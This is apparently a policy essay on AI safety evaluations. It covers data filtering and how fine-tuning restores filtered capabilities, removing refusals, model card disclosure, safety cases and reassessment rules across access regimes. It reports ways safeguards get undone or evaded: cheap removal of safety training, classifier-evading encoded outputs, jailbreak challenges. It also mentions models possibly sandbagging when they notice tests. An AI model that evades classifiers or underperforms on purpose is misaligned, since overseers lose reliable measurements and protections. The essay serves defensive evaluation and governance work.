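Filtering worked, and worked better in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.12 for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. But most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the family that includes influenza showed almost none. A developer that reported only the average could easily give the impression that filtering had made its model much worse at predicting the effects of influenza mutations, when it had barely changed those predictions.

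Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored model and the unfiltered one were practically indistinguishable. An attacker could also regain some ability without the removed data. Training the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still performed worse.

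This result is limited evidence about language models. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm. Their cost figures leave out the work of finding data, which is small here because most viral sequences are public. Instructions for making a weapon are not collected in a database, and some of the skill is never written down. The study refutes the general claim that filtered weights are safe because they never contained the knowledge, but it does not establish that $80 would restore weapons knowledge to a large language model.

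Filtering a model's training data can leave much of a dangerous capability in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the filtered model lost about a third of its lead over random guessing. Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to work best when it covers an entire field of science, and less well on niche topics. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was one of the efforts that had disappointing results. It is unclear whether filtering can help much in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

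### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. As in the protein study, filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

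The two studies appear to disagree about how model size affects the fine-tuning needed to recover lost capabilities. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less, as a share of the computing power used to train them. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need more, as a share of their training tokens. Differences in training setup may explain part of the conflict. Rathi and Radford trained larger language models on more data, so the amount of fine-tuning could rise while its share fell. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data, so the share could fall only if the amount of fine-tuning also fell.

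In the protein study, the computing cost of restoring the capability by fine-tuning rose from about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion, roughly in proportion to model size. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the cost rose faster than model size. Restoring the capability in a 300-billion-parameter model would cost around $8,000 if the cost grew in proportion to size, or around $800,000 if it grew with the square of size. These are crude extrapolations from small protein models. The difference between them matters a great deal for a lone attacker, though a government laboratory could afford either amount.

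The protection also depends on what developers filter and how. For the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing a filter that replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method. A developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" could describe either kind of filtering.

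### Choosing a margin

If a test measured knowledge in a way that refusals could not affect, a sensible margin for the effect of removing refusals is a few points plus the sampling error. The four-point gain in the smallest Qwen model is the closest to a worst case in these studies. If the test counted refusals as failures, no fixed margin is enough, because removing them can raise compliance from almost zero to 98%.

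For a model that has undergone unlearning, the developer should start from the score before unlearning. For a filtered model, the equivalent is the score of an unfiltered model of the same size and design. Few developers will train a large model twice, so in practice they may have to fine-tune the filtered model on the removed material until its score stops rising. If the score is still below the threshold, filtering gives some extra protection. If the score is above the threshold, the developer is relying on attackers being unable to find the data or pay for the training. That may be a fair argument about a particular group of attackers, but once anyone can retrain the model, it no longer shows that the model lacks the ability.

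Filtering is more useful for hosted fine-tuning, because the provider can refuse training data about the filtered subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge. But the protein models partly recovered when trained on non-viral data, which is a reason to test each model for such recovery and to include training data from neighbouring fields in the tests.

For open weights, none of these studies measured how much a capable, unfiltered large language model gains from long training in a dangerous subject. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples, and the larger experiments mostly tested how quickly a weakened model could catch up with an ordinary one. A developer therefore cannot take a margin of 5 or 10 points from this research and assume it is conservative. It has to train its own model as an attacker would and measure how much the score rises. Even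 then, no one knows how much practical help five points on a multiple-choice test represent for a would-be attacker, so the developer needs other evidence that the test's threshold is set correctly.

Results from small models are a poor substitute for that work. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so even fully restoring the filtered knowledge would have produced a weak assistant. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they therefore need more extensive filtering. They add that a model might piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents that pass every filter. A small model may fail at this only because it reasons badly. Size could also help the developer, since retraining a very large model costs more and takes more skill. Which effect matters more probably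 differs between subjects. In virology, an attacker may need papers and laboratory data that are hard to assemble, while a strong programming model already has most of what it needs to write an exploit, whatever its developer removed.

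## Stating the test conditions in a model card

A developer can choose a sensible margin only if it knows how the testers got the original score. By the time it considers publishing the weights, a year may have passed and the testers may have left. Outside readers have only what the developer published, usually in a model card. This document describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and OpenAI and some other companies call theirs a system card.

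### The conditions to record

Seven facts about a dangerous capability test determine which later decisions its result can support.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that the testers used, and how it differs from the released one | Later training may have added abilities that the test never measured |
| Which safeguards were on: trained refusals, classifiers, both or neither | Readers mistake a blocked ability for a missing one |
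| How often the model refused, and whether refusals counted as wrong answers | Readers compare two scores that measure different things |
| The tools the model had and the number of attempts at each task | A model that fails most of the time looks as if it always fails |
| Whether the testers fine-tuned the model, on what data and at what cost | Readers cannot tell whether training failed to help or nobody tried it |
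| The attacker's assumed skill, money and time | Someone applies a result about a lone novice to a government laboratory |
| The access regimes that the result covers, and those it does not | Someone cites an API result in favour of publishing the weights |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company, which makes the Grok models, ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". If the remaining training only adjusted the model's tone, the difference hardly matters. If it taught the model to work from a command line, the hacking score was out of date on the day of release. One more sentence about what changed after the tests would let readers decide.

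The card should give a general ability score for both the helpful-only variant and the released model, because removing refusals may have made the variant less capable.

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 5% of its tries. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over fifty tries, it is about 92%. A card that gives only the 5% figure is misleading if customers can run the model repeatedly. Repetition helps most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked, as with a break-in. Someone who gets ten different answers to a virology question may not know which to trust. Developers should therefore state whether they averaged the attempts or counted the best one.

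"We fine-tuned the model" is incomplete, because it could mean training to remove refusals or training to add knowledge. If the testers did no fine-tuning, the developer should state that too.

The record also needs a date, because cards change. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its cards, for example with new evaluations after it revises a model. A dated change log lets readers see which tests came before which products. OpenAI (2026) keeps one in its card for GPT-6 Astra. The company noted some updated alignment tests in September 2026 and, a week later, added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Readers who want to apply an earlier test result to those agents can see that the agents were added later and check whether the testers gave the model comparable tools and running time.

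### Cards for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.20

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes its main findings. Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and Astra also meets High for AI self-improvement. These findings also hold under wider access, so they need fewer qualifications than the negative ones. The negative findings are that Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for self-improvement and, by implication, that neither model reaches Critical in biology.

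OpenAI described the conditions of one biology test well, in a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science used "a railfree model" to look for sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, uses "railfree" for a variant with neither model-level nor system-level biological safeguards, so refusals and filters should not explain a poor result. The experts wrote short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker "lacking specialized knowledge" who is just starting to look for ideas. They concluded that Astra "shows weakness" at this kind of threat ideation.

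Because OpenAI described the attacker, readers can judge how widely the finding applies. A test that imitates a novice is weak evidence about what an expert could get from the same model with detailed prompts, and the Critical threshold in biology covers help to experts. This does not undermine OpenAI's overall conclusion, because it called the exercise a pilot and used other evaluations to assess the Critical level. But the experts' verdict alone does not show that Astra could not help an expert.

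OpenAI describes Astra as the first model "we are deploying externally" that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, and says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models. The release therefore depends on a safeguards argument. "Externally" excludes OpenAI's own staff but covers both ordinary customers and approved users with fewer filters, whose access needs a different argument.

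Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the program and assesses capabilities and safeguards separately. Its cybersecurity chapter covers threat models, capability levels and elicitation, while another chapter covers tests of the misuse safeguards and has its own conclusion.

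This separation follows from how Google defines risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise assesses inherent risk first, then residual risk after mitigation. The relevant finding for Fairwind's defenders comes from a test without guardrails, but for everyone else the strength of the guardrails matters too. A single verdict that the risk was acceptable would not show which group it applied to.

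The Gemini 4 report is more than 90 pages long. When Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, at least one AI governance expert called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune. The extra length helps only if readers can tell which variant produced each score and which users the score applies to.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is eight pages long and leaves several of the seven conditions unclear. xAI reports "pre-mitigation performance" on its tests of dangerous capabilities, meaning performance "before safeguards are implemented". It also writes that results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it states otherwise, and it counts refusal training among the model's safeguards. A final checkpoint would normally include that training. Perhaps the testers only switched off the input filters, or perhaps they used a checkpoint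 without refusal training, in which case a low score would justify loosening more of the safeguards. xAI does not explain which it did.

xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 gives refusal rates for a separate set of harmful requests but not for the capability tests, and it does not explain how xAI scored any refusals on those tests. This makes comparisons with other models unreliable. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting difficult laboratory work. SecureBio reports about 61% for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding questions the model refused. If Grok had refused 11% of the questions and xAI had counted those as wrong, its score excluding refusals would also be about 61%. The card does not indicate whether this happened.

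xAI gives no number of attempts for the capability tests and mentions neither fine-tuning nor the attacker's budget. It ran these tests only in single-agent mode, although Grok 4.20 also has a multi-agent mode. In single-agent mode the model solved 53% of CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. If several agents working together can solve more, the score understates what users of the other mode could do.

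xAI concludes overall that, "with safeguards", Grok 4.20 does not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. At the time, people could use it through xAI's web and mobile apps. The card also mentions use through an API but does not say whether the conclusion applies there. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was clearer because it named the web product and the API as the two deployments it covered.

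The distinction matters for Grok 4.20 because API customers can usually write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of scenarios where it worked as an agent, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of scenarios in both cases. The newer model follows system prompts better, including harmful ones, so evidence from the apps may understate the risk of misuse through an API.

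All three companies also looked for signs that a model recognised when it was being tested, which could lead it to underperform on purpose. Google covers this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where readers need it. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz, who worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have held back on the biology tests. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 expressed awareness of being tested in 9% of its audit scenarios, and cautions that a model may also notice a test without mentioning it. The 9% figure comes from an audit of the model's behaviour, so it does not show whether Grok recognised the biology questions as a test.

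### AEF-1 and other checks on disclosure

A company that writes its own model card decides what to leave out. AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses the transparency of independent assessments. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, and its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against it. SecureBio also discloses that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full capabilities but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

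Such a review gives readers a fixed list they can use to find gaps, which is more useful than a general promise of openness. But SecureBio reviewed its own work, and a standard for outside evaluators does not supply what a developer's card leaves out. An outside report can describe the variant it tested very clearly even if the developer is vague about the tests behind its own threshold decision.

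Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies' disclosures item by item. Its *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, gives Google no point on disclosure of what it pays for licensed training data. These scores put pressure on companies to publish more, but they cannot show whether a particular capability result supports a particular release, because that depends on the disclosed conditions considered together.

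Outside evaluators can examine that fit if the developer gives them enough access. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they can support both the assessment of a model's capabilities and the assessment of its mitigations. A card that mentions "independent testing" should specify which of the two it covered. For example, outside testers tried to break Grok's refusals, but that work did not confirm its biology scores. They also worked with an early snapshot, while xAI's own results came mostly from the final model.

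### Rewriting a loose sentence

People quote sentences like "The model does not reach the threshold" without their context. OpenAI's finding about Sol has the same form. A developer can make such a sentence safer to quote by rewriting it as a scope statement, which specifies the access regimes that the result covers.

Take the invented biology model from earlier, whose helpful-only variant scored 44 against a threshold of 50, and suppose that the test has 1,000 questions. The developer could write:

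> In May 2026 we tested a helpful-only variant of the released checkpoint with all classifiers off. It answered 44% of 1,000 weapons biology questions correctly (standard error 1.6 points), below the 50% threshold. It refused 1% of the questions, and we counted refusals as wrong. It had web search and one attempt at each question. We did not train it on biological data. We assumed an attacker with a basic science education, $1,000 and three months. The result covers chat and API access for such attackers, with classifiers on or off. It does not cover hosted fine-tuning or open weights.

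"Helpful-only variant of the released checkpoint" links the tested model to the released one and shows that the developer tried to remove refusals. From the date, readers can see that the result doesn't cover any training after May. "With all classifiers off" avoids the ambiguity of "without safeguards".

The model missed the threshold by six points, nearly four standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the result. The phrase "does not reach" alone could describe a margin of one point or forty. Given the refusal rate, the model would score only 45% even if it knew every answer it refused to give, so refusals don't explain the shortfall either.

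The sentence about web search and single attempts limits the result to similar conditions. If the developer later connects the model to a licensed database of laboratory protocols, readers can see that the test did not include the database. The wording on training is deliberately narrow because "We did not fine-tune the model" would probably be false, since developers often make a helpful-only variant by fine-tuning. For open weights, the important fact is that nobody tried to teach the model more biology.

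The description of the attacker also keeps readers from assuming that a result still holds because the access regime has not changed. A developer that sells API access only to individuals might later sell it to companies with large research budgets, which could build better software around the model. The final two sentences commit the developer to a conclusion about what the test covers. Without them, readers have to work this out themselves, and someone who wants to publish the weights has an incentive to interpret the test's coverage broadly.

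If the developer later trains the variant on 5,000 virology papers for three days on one server and the score rises to 47%, the developer should replace the sentence about training with those details. It could then extend the result to hosted fine-tuning by customers with similar data and budgets. It might still exclude open weights, because three points is a thin margin for that kind of access.

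### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A list of dangerous topics on which a model rarely refuses would show attackers where to begin. A training recipe that raised a model's virology score would save them from having to develop their own. The software that testers built for a hacking evaluation might also be valuable to competitors.

A developer can still state the conditions in outline. An attacker gains very little from learning that the testers used a helpful-only variant, turned the classifiers off and allowed one attempt. For fine-tuning, readers need the kind and amount of data and the cost of the computing, but not the papers or the training settings. OpenAI did something similar with its pandemic experts. It withheld specific findings because, as Turner quotes the company, publishing them "could itself pose a safety risk", but it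 still described the variant, the style of prompting, the attacker and the overall verdict.

A near miss is harder to handle. Suppose $500 of fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 49%, one point below the threshold. If the developer publishes both scores, attackers learn that fine-tuning works and that slightly more might be enough. They cannot act on this while the developer hosts the model and does not offer fine-tuning. They could if the weights were public, but a one-point margin is a poor basis for releasing them. The objection to publishing the scores is therefore strongest when the weights should not be released anyway.

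A developer that withholds a test condition should say so, or readers may assume that nobody ran the test. Stanford CRFM's index sets a precedent by allowing a company to earn the point on payments for licensed data if it states that its contracts forbid disclosure. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has gone further and argued for maximum transparency in what evaluators share, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Even a developer that publishes only an outline should keep the prompts, data and settings, because its staff will need them to repeat the test when access changes.

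## Writing the access conditions into a safety case

A scope statement lists the access regimes a test result covers. To also explain why a score below the threshold makes the model safe enough to offer, a developer can write a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long needed safety cases.

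*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments break this objective into claims small enough for evidence, such as a test result, to support. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

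The scope of a safety case should include access because the risk from the same weights depends on who can reach them, what those people can do to them, and whether the developer can still step in. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state whether they will release the weights or offer only an API. They also want developers to list later changes, such as further fine-tuning or wider access, and to state which ones the case already covers and which require an updated case. Reviewers should presume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so if the scope doesn't mention open weights, the case doesn't cover them.

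### Where an inability argument depends on access

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use through an API. An AI assistant flags violations to staff. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tried. If that is true, it should hardly matter whether accounts are free or use is monitored.

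The imaginary developer's safety margin allows for a year of better prompts and surrounding software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer must write a new safety case. With an API, only the developer can train the model further, so it knows when that training exceeds the margin. If the weights are public, other people can train the model, and the developer may never find out.

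*Safety case template for frontier AI* works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in more detail, in four steps:

1. The top claim is that the model, once deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Risk models describe who might attack what, and how. In the main example, someone like a data analyst, with $1,000 and several weeks, uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security professional could.
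3. Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. The model tries to find a string of characters hidden in a test system, and the developer sets the passing score by how well people of different skill levels do.
4. Evaluation results show that the model scored too low to help the attacker that much, along with evidence that the testers got the most out of it.

Each step of the safety case depends on how people can access the model. The top claim must specify API access or open release, and an open release requires more foresight because nobody can take the model offline afterwards. The data analyst's $1,000 budget is a reasonable limit on what one person can do through an API, but it is a poor guide to what that person could do by downloading a version that a better-funded team has improved. The proxy tasks must also account for attackers who build software that lets the model work in steps, as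 API customers can.

In the fourth step, the testers have to match the attacker's effort, including any fine-tuning. Even then, a government may have a private database of software vulnerabilities that makes better training data than anything the testers have. The cyber template suggests setting a more cautious threshold to allow for this.

The template defines inability as being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards", yet part of its argument relies on safeguards. It divides cyber risk into familiar kinds of attack, which testers can try, and kinds nobody has thought of yet. For the new kinds, the developer monitors how people use the model, revises the case if an unfamiliar attack appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. Only a developer that hosts the model can do all of this. The template acknowledges that monitoring may not catch harm from open models in time,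 but offers no solution. A developer that reused this case for an open release would have no answer to new kinds of attack, even if the model had failed every test.

### A safeguards argument for an API

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start with a model that can give meaningful help with a dangerous task. An inability argument is therefore unavailable. Their imaginary developer argues that the expected harm stays below a limit because of the safeguards, and it supports this with three claims:

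- The only way the model could push the risk above the limit is by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- While the safeguards and procedures are in place, the risk from that path stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The safeguards include trained refusals, identity checks, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and account bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. It updates the model and classifiers every day to block new jailbreaks.

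To test the safeguards, the developer hires a red team, people who try to get harmful answers out of the protected model, and records how long each answer takes them. It then estimates the yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attacks attempted each year, *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds, *p(t)* is an attacker's chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

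In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk only by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting round the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and someone who gives up after six weeks never gets that far. These numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It still shows that the red team has to measure how long it takes to get round the safeguards.

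The case also relies on the developer's ability to respond quickly when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a new jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attacks take time to prepare. The developer has promised to fix such problems within one month, if necessary by restricting access, so it acts in time. A month would be too slow if an attacker needed only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

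The developer argues that the safeguards will stay in place because nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. This argument is reasonable for an API but not for open weights. Clymer and colleagues deal only with APIs and leave out other approaches, such as arguing that an open model strengthens society's defences enough to offset the danger.

### One case under three access regimes

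The invented biology model's helpful-only variant scored 44% against a threshold of 50%. The developer wants to offer the model through an API and claims that this won't raise the risk of a mass-casualty attack above its limit. The first column of the table lists the five claims that support this conclusion, and the other columns show how wider access affects them.

| Claim in the API case | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
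|---|---|---|
| 1. The risk models cover the ways a person with basic science training, $1,000 and three months could do mass harm with the model's help | Survives if the customers are similar | Needs new evidence about better-funded attackers and people who use their altered copies |
| 2. A model that scores below 50% gives such a person too little help to matter | Survives | Survives for that person; needs new evidence for experts |
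| 3. The released checkpoint scored 44% without refusals or classifiers | Survives | Survives |
| 4. Nobody with this kind of access can bring the model to 50% | Needs new evidence from adversarial fine-tuning | Needs new evidence from adversarial fine-tuning on the scale of a capable team |
| 5. If someone finds a better method, the developer will notice and restrict access within a month | Needs new evidence that monitoring works on customised models | Fails |

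Claim 3 remains true after every change because it is about something that already happened. Someone who wants to widen access could easily cite it as if it were claim 4.

Losing refusals through hosted fine-tuning does not weaken this case, because the 44% score came from a model without refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's trained protections through its fine-tuning API. The danger is that customers might teach the model more biology. In the earlier example, the model scored 47% after training on virology papers, and that result would support claim 4 for similar customers.

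Claim 5 needs its own test because a customer might, for example, train the model to answer in a code that the output classifier can't decode. If the developer also relies on inspecting customers' training data, it should add a claim about those inspections to the case and test how much harmful data gets past them.

Claim 5 fails completely when the weights are open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of monitoring and the loss of control over access among five distinctive properties of open models. The API case could tolerate an imperfect claim 4 because the developer could fall back on claim 5. Without that fallback, as Tse and colleagues argue, the safety margin has to be different. The three points left by a fine-tuned score of 47% are too few. The developer would need a much lower score, or strong evidence that the threshold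 is cautious. It could also argue that the release adds little marginal risk, but that would be a new case with a different top claim.

Suppose another model scores 60% without refusals. Its developer can't make an inability argument, so it uses the safeguards argument, with the invented figures of 20 days of work and 40 days of evasion. If fine-tuning removes the refusals but the classifiers remain, evasion might take only 15 days. The attacker who gives up after six weeks could then finish in five. The developer could still ban users and restrict access, but it would have to repeat the red-team exercise on fine-tuned versions to find the real evasion time.

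If the developer publishes the weights, evading the safeguards may take only as long as downloading a copy that someone else has altered. Toh and Jain cite work in which undoing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cost less than $200. The claims about red-team effort, quick correction and lasting safeguards all fail. The 60% score still holds, but it is now evidence against the release.

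### Conditions that void the case

A developer should decide in advance what would make the case invalid, before it has a commercial reason to interpret a change generously. For the first model, it could write:

> This case covers chat and API access to the checkpoint we tested in May 2026, for attackers with the skills, money and time described in the test report. It expires on 31 May 2027. It lapses immediately if we offer fine-tuning, connect the model to a database of laboratory protocols, or lose control of the weights. It also lapses if anyone gets the model to score 48% on the same test using a method available to API customers. If staff take more than two days to review flagged accounts, the head of safety must stop new sign-ups until they catch up.

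Anyone with the relevant records can check whether one of these events has happened. A phrase like "a significant change in access" would leave the decision to people who may want the change. The 48% trigger is below the threshold so that the developer has time to act. The sentence about flagged accounts is there because claim 5 could become false without any change to the model or to customers' access. It also names a person who must respond.

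If the case lapses, the developer should stop relying on it and may have to restrict access while repairing the argument. The developer need not start from scratch. If it has noted which access regime each claim depends on, it can immediately see that a proposal to offer fine-tuning means rechecking claims 4 and 5.

The developer also needs a way to notice gradual changes. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking the figures the case depends on, such as how often refusals work in practice, and updating the case at set intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues would keep a red team working throughout deployment and forecast the risk a month ahead, because the developer has a month to respond.

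Lapse conditions do little for an open release, because the developer can withdraw the safety case but not the model.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering without most of its method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers usually write one to justify a deployment, on the grounds that tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and for which test flights are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

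The criticism is fair for much of this work, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who already ask developers to start the case during development and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion brief. AI developers also know less about how their systems work than aircraft designers do. They don't understand in detail how their models produce answers, so they have to rely heavily on tests.

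One of the objections, that the cyber template leaves out a step in its argument, bears directly on access. The template claims that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, and cites as evidence that the developer monitors the model and has plans to revise the case and shut the model down. It doesn't explain how this evidence supports the claim. The missing argument would be something like "We would see a new kind of attack early enough to switch off the model before it did serious damage." Writing that argument out makes it obvious that it doesn't apply to a model people have downloaded.

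Planning for a system's whole life also includes considering early how access to it may change. A company that expects to publish a model's weights next year should take this into account when it chooses the training data, because filtering that data can hold up better after publication than refusals can. If the company first considers open release after training, it can no longer filter the data and can only test the model it has.

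Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which are running lists of hazards and the actions taken against them. A developer could add a column for the access regimes in which each protection works. This would help in their own short example, where the developer reduces the risk of weapons assistance first by training the model on human feedback and then by deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The example doesn't mention who has access to the model. Both measures are model-level safeguards, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model may be able to remove them.

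### A published argument from Anthropic

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a safeguards argument and states its access conditions. Level 3 is a set of stricter protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company argues that a would-be attacker without expertise needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that its classifiers make sustained help hard to get. It expects highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across most weapons questions to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

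That estimate assumes Anthropic can find and fix jailbreaks on its own servers. Ordinary users have to get past the classifiers. Anthropic exempts some approved users, but it vets them by hand and continues to monitor their use. The company treats theft of the weights as a separate threat, including the possibility that a thief makes an unprotected copy widely available. It considers this unlikely because of its security. Publishing the weights would create the same situation deliberately, so the argument doesn't extend to an open release.

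Anthropic promised to reassess the argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days if a meaningful change could weaken it. Before the company offers "a significantly new form of access", such as fine-tuning, a responsible officer must consider all the monitored factors again. This condition is useful but weaker than a lapse clause, because it doesn't require new tests.

New tests could matter a lot. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic notes that the participants faced earlier classifiers, and that the ones it uses in production are smaller and may be less robust.

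Anthropic has since begun to publish wider assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers all its models, including those it runs only internally, and the company expects to issue a new report every three to six months. Each report needs a cutoff date as well as a scope. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covers events only up to 15 July, and that the trust entitled to request an outside review had not done so.

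The August report disclosed that one of the stated safeguards had been missing on an entire access route. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 contractors had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's 2025 argument had included a plan to check whether it could still provide its safeguards wherever it deployed its models. The February report's summary listed the classifiers among the company's protections while they were still off on these platforms. A developer that lists only its customers and products in its access conditions could easily leave out contractors like these.

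## Which changes of access call for a new assessment

A developer writes the lapse conditions in a safety case for one model. Company policies, a European code of practice and a Californian law set general rules for when a developer must reassess a model. Several list fine-tuning or open weights as a reason to reassess, but they leave the developer to judge, at least at first, whether a change is big enough to require it.

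### OpenAI's rule and its footnote

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) relies on two internal reports, either of which can go out of date without the other. The Capabilities Report contains a model's test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.

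OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. One of its examples is a significant change in deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, that makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". Releasing the weights therefore doesn't automatically invalidate an old result. The Capabilities Report could still apply if the testers had already trained the model as an attacker might, but a Safeguards Report that depended on classifiers could not.

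OpenAI's rule is that testers should match their elicitation to the access they expect users to have. By default, the company tests a variant that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available surrounding software. If that variant scores below the threshold, the result should still hold when a filter is removed. But testers would normally have fine-tuned the model only if the company already expected to release the weights, so a later decision to release them calls for a new assessment.

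In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI presumes that models it fine-tunes or distils from a below-threshold model ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The footnote mostly covers changes to the model, while the rule on deployment conditions mostly covers changes in what users can do. If OpenAI distils a model and also publishes the new model's weights, it makes both kinds of change, and the footnote should not excuse it from asking what an attacker could do with those weights.

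The footnote is partly circular. The framework covers distilled models and incremental updates if they show "unexpectedly significant increases" in capability. OpenAI can find an unexpected increase only by testing, yet it promises automated tests only for models the framework covers. The practical answer is to run the automated tests on every derived model and save the slow expert work for those whose scores rise.

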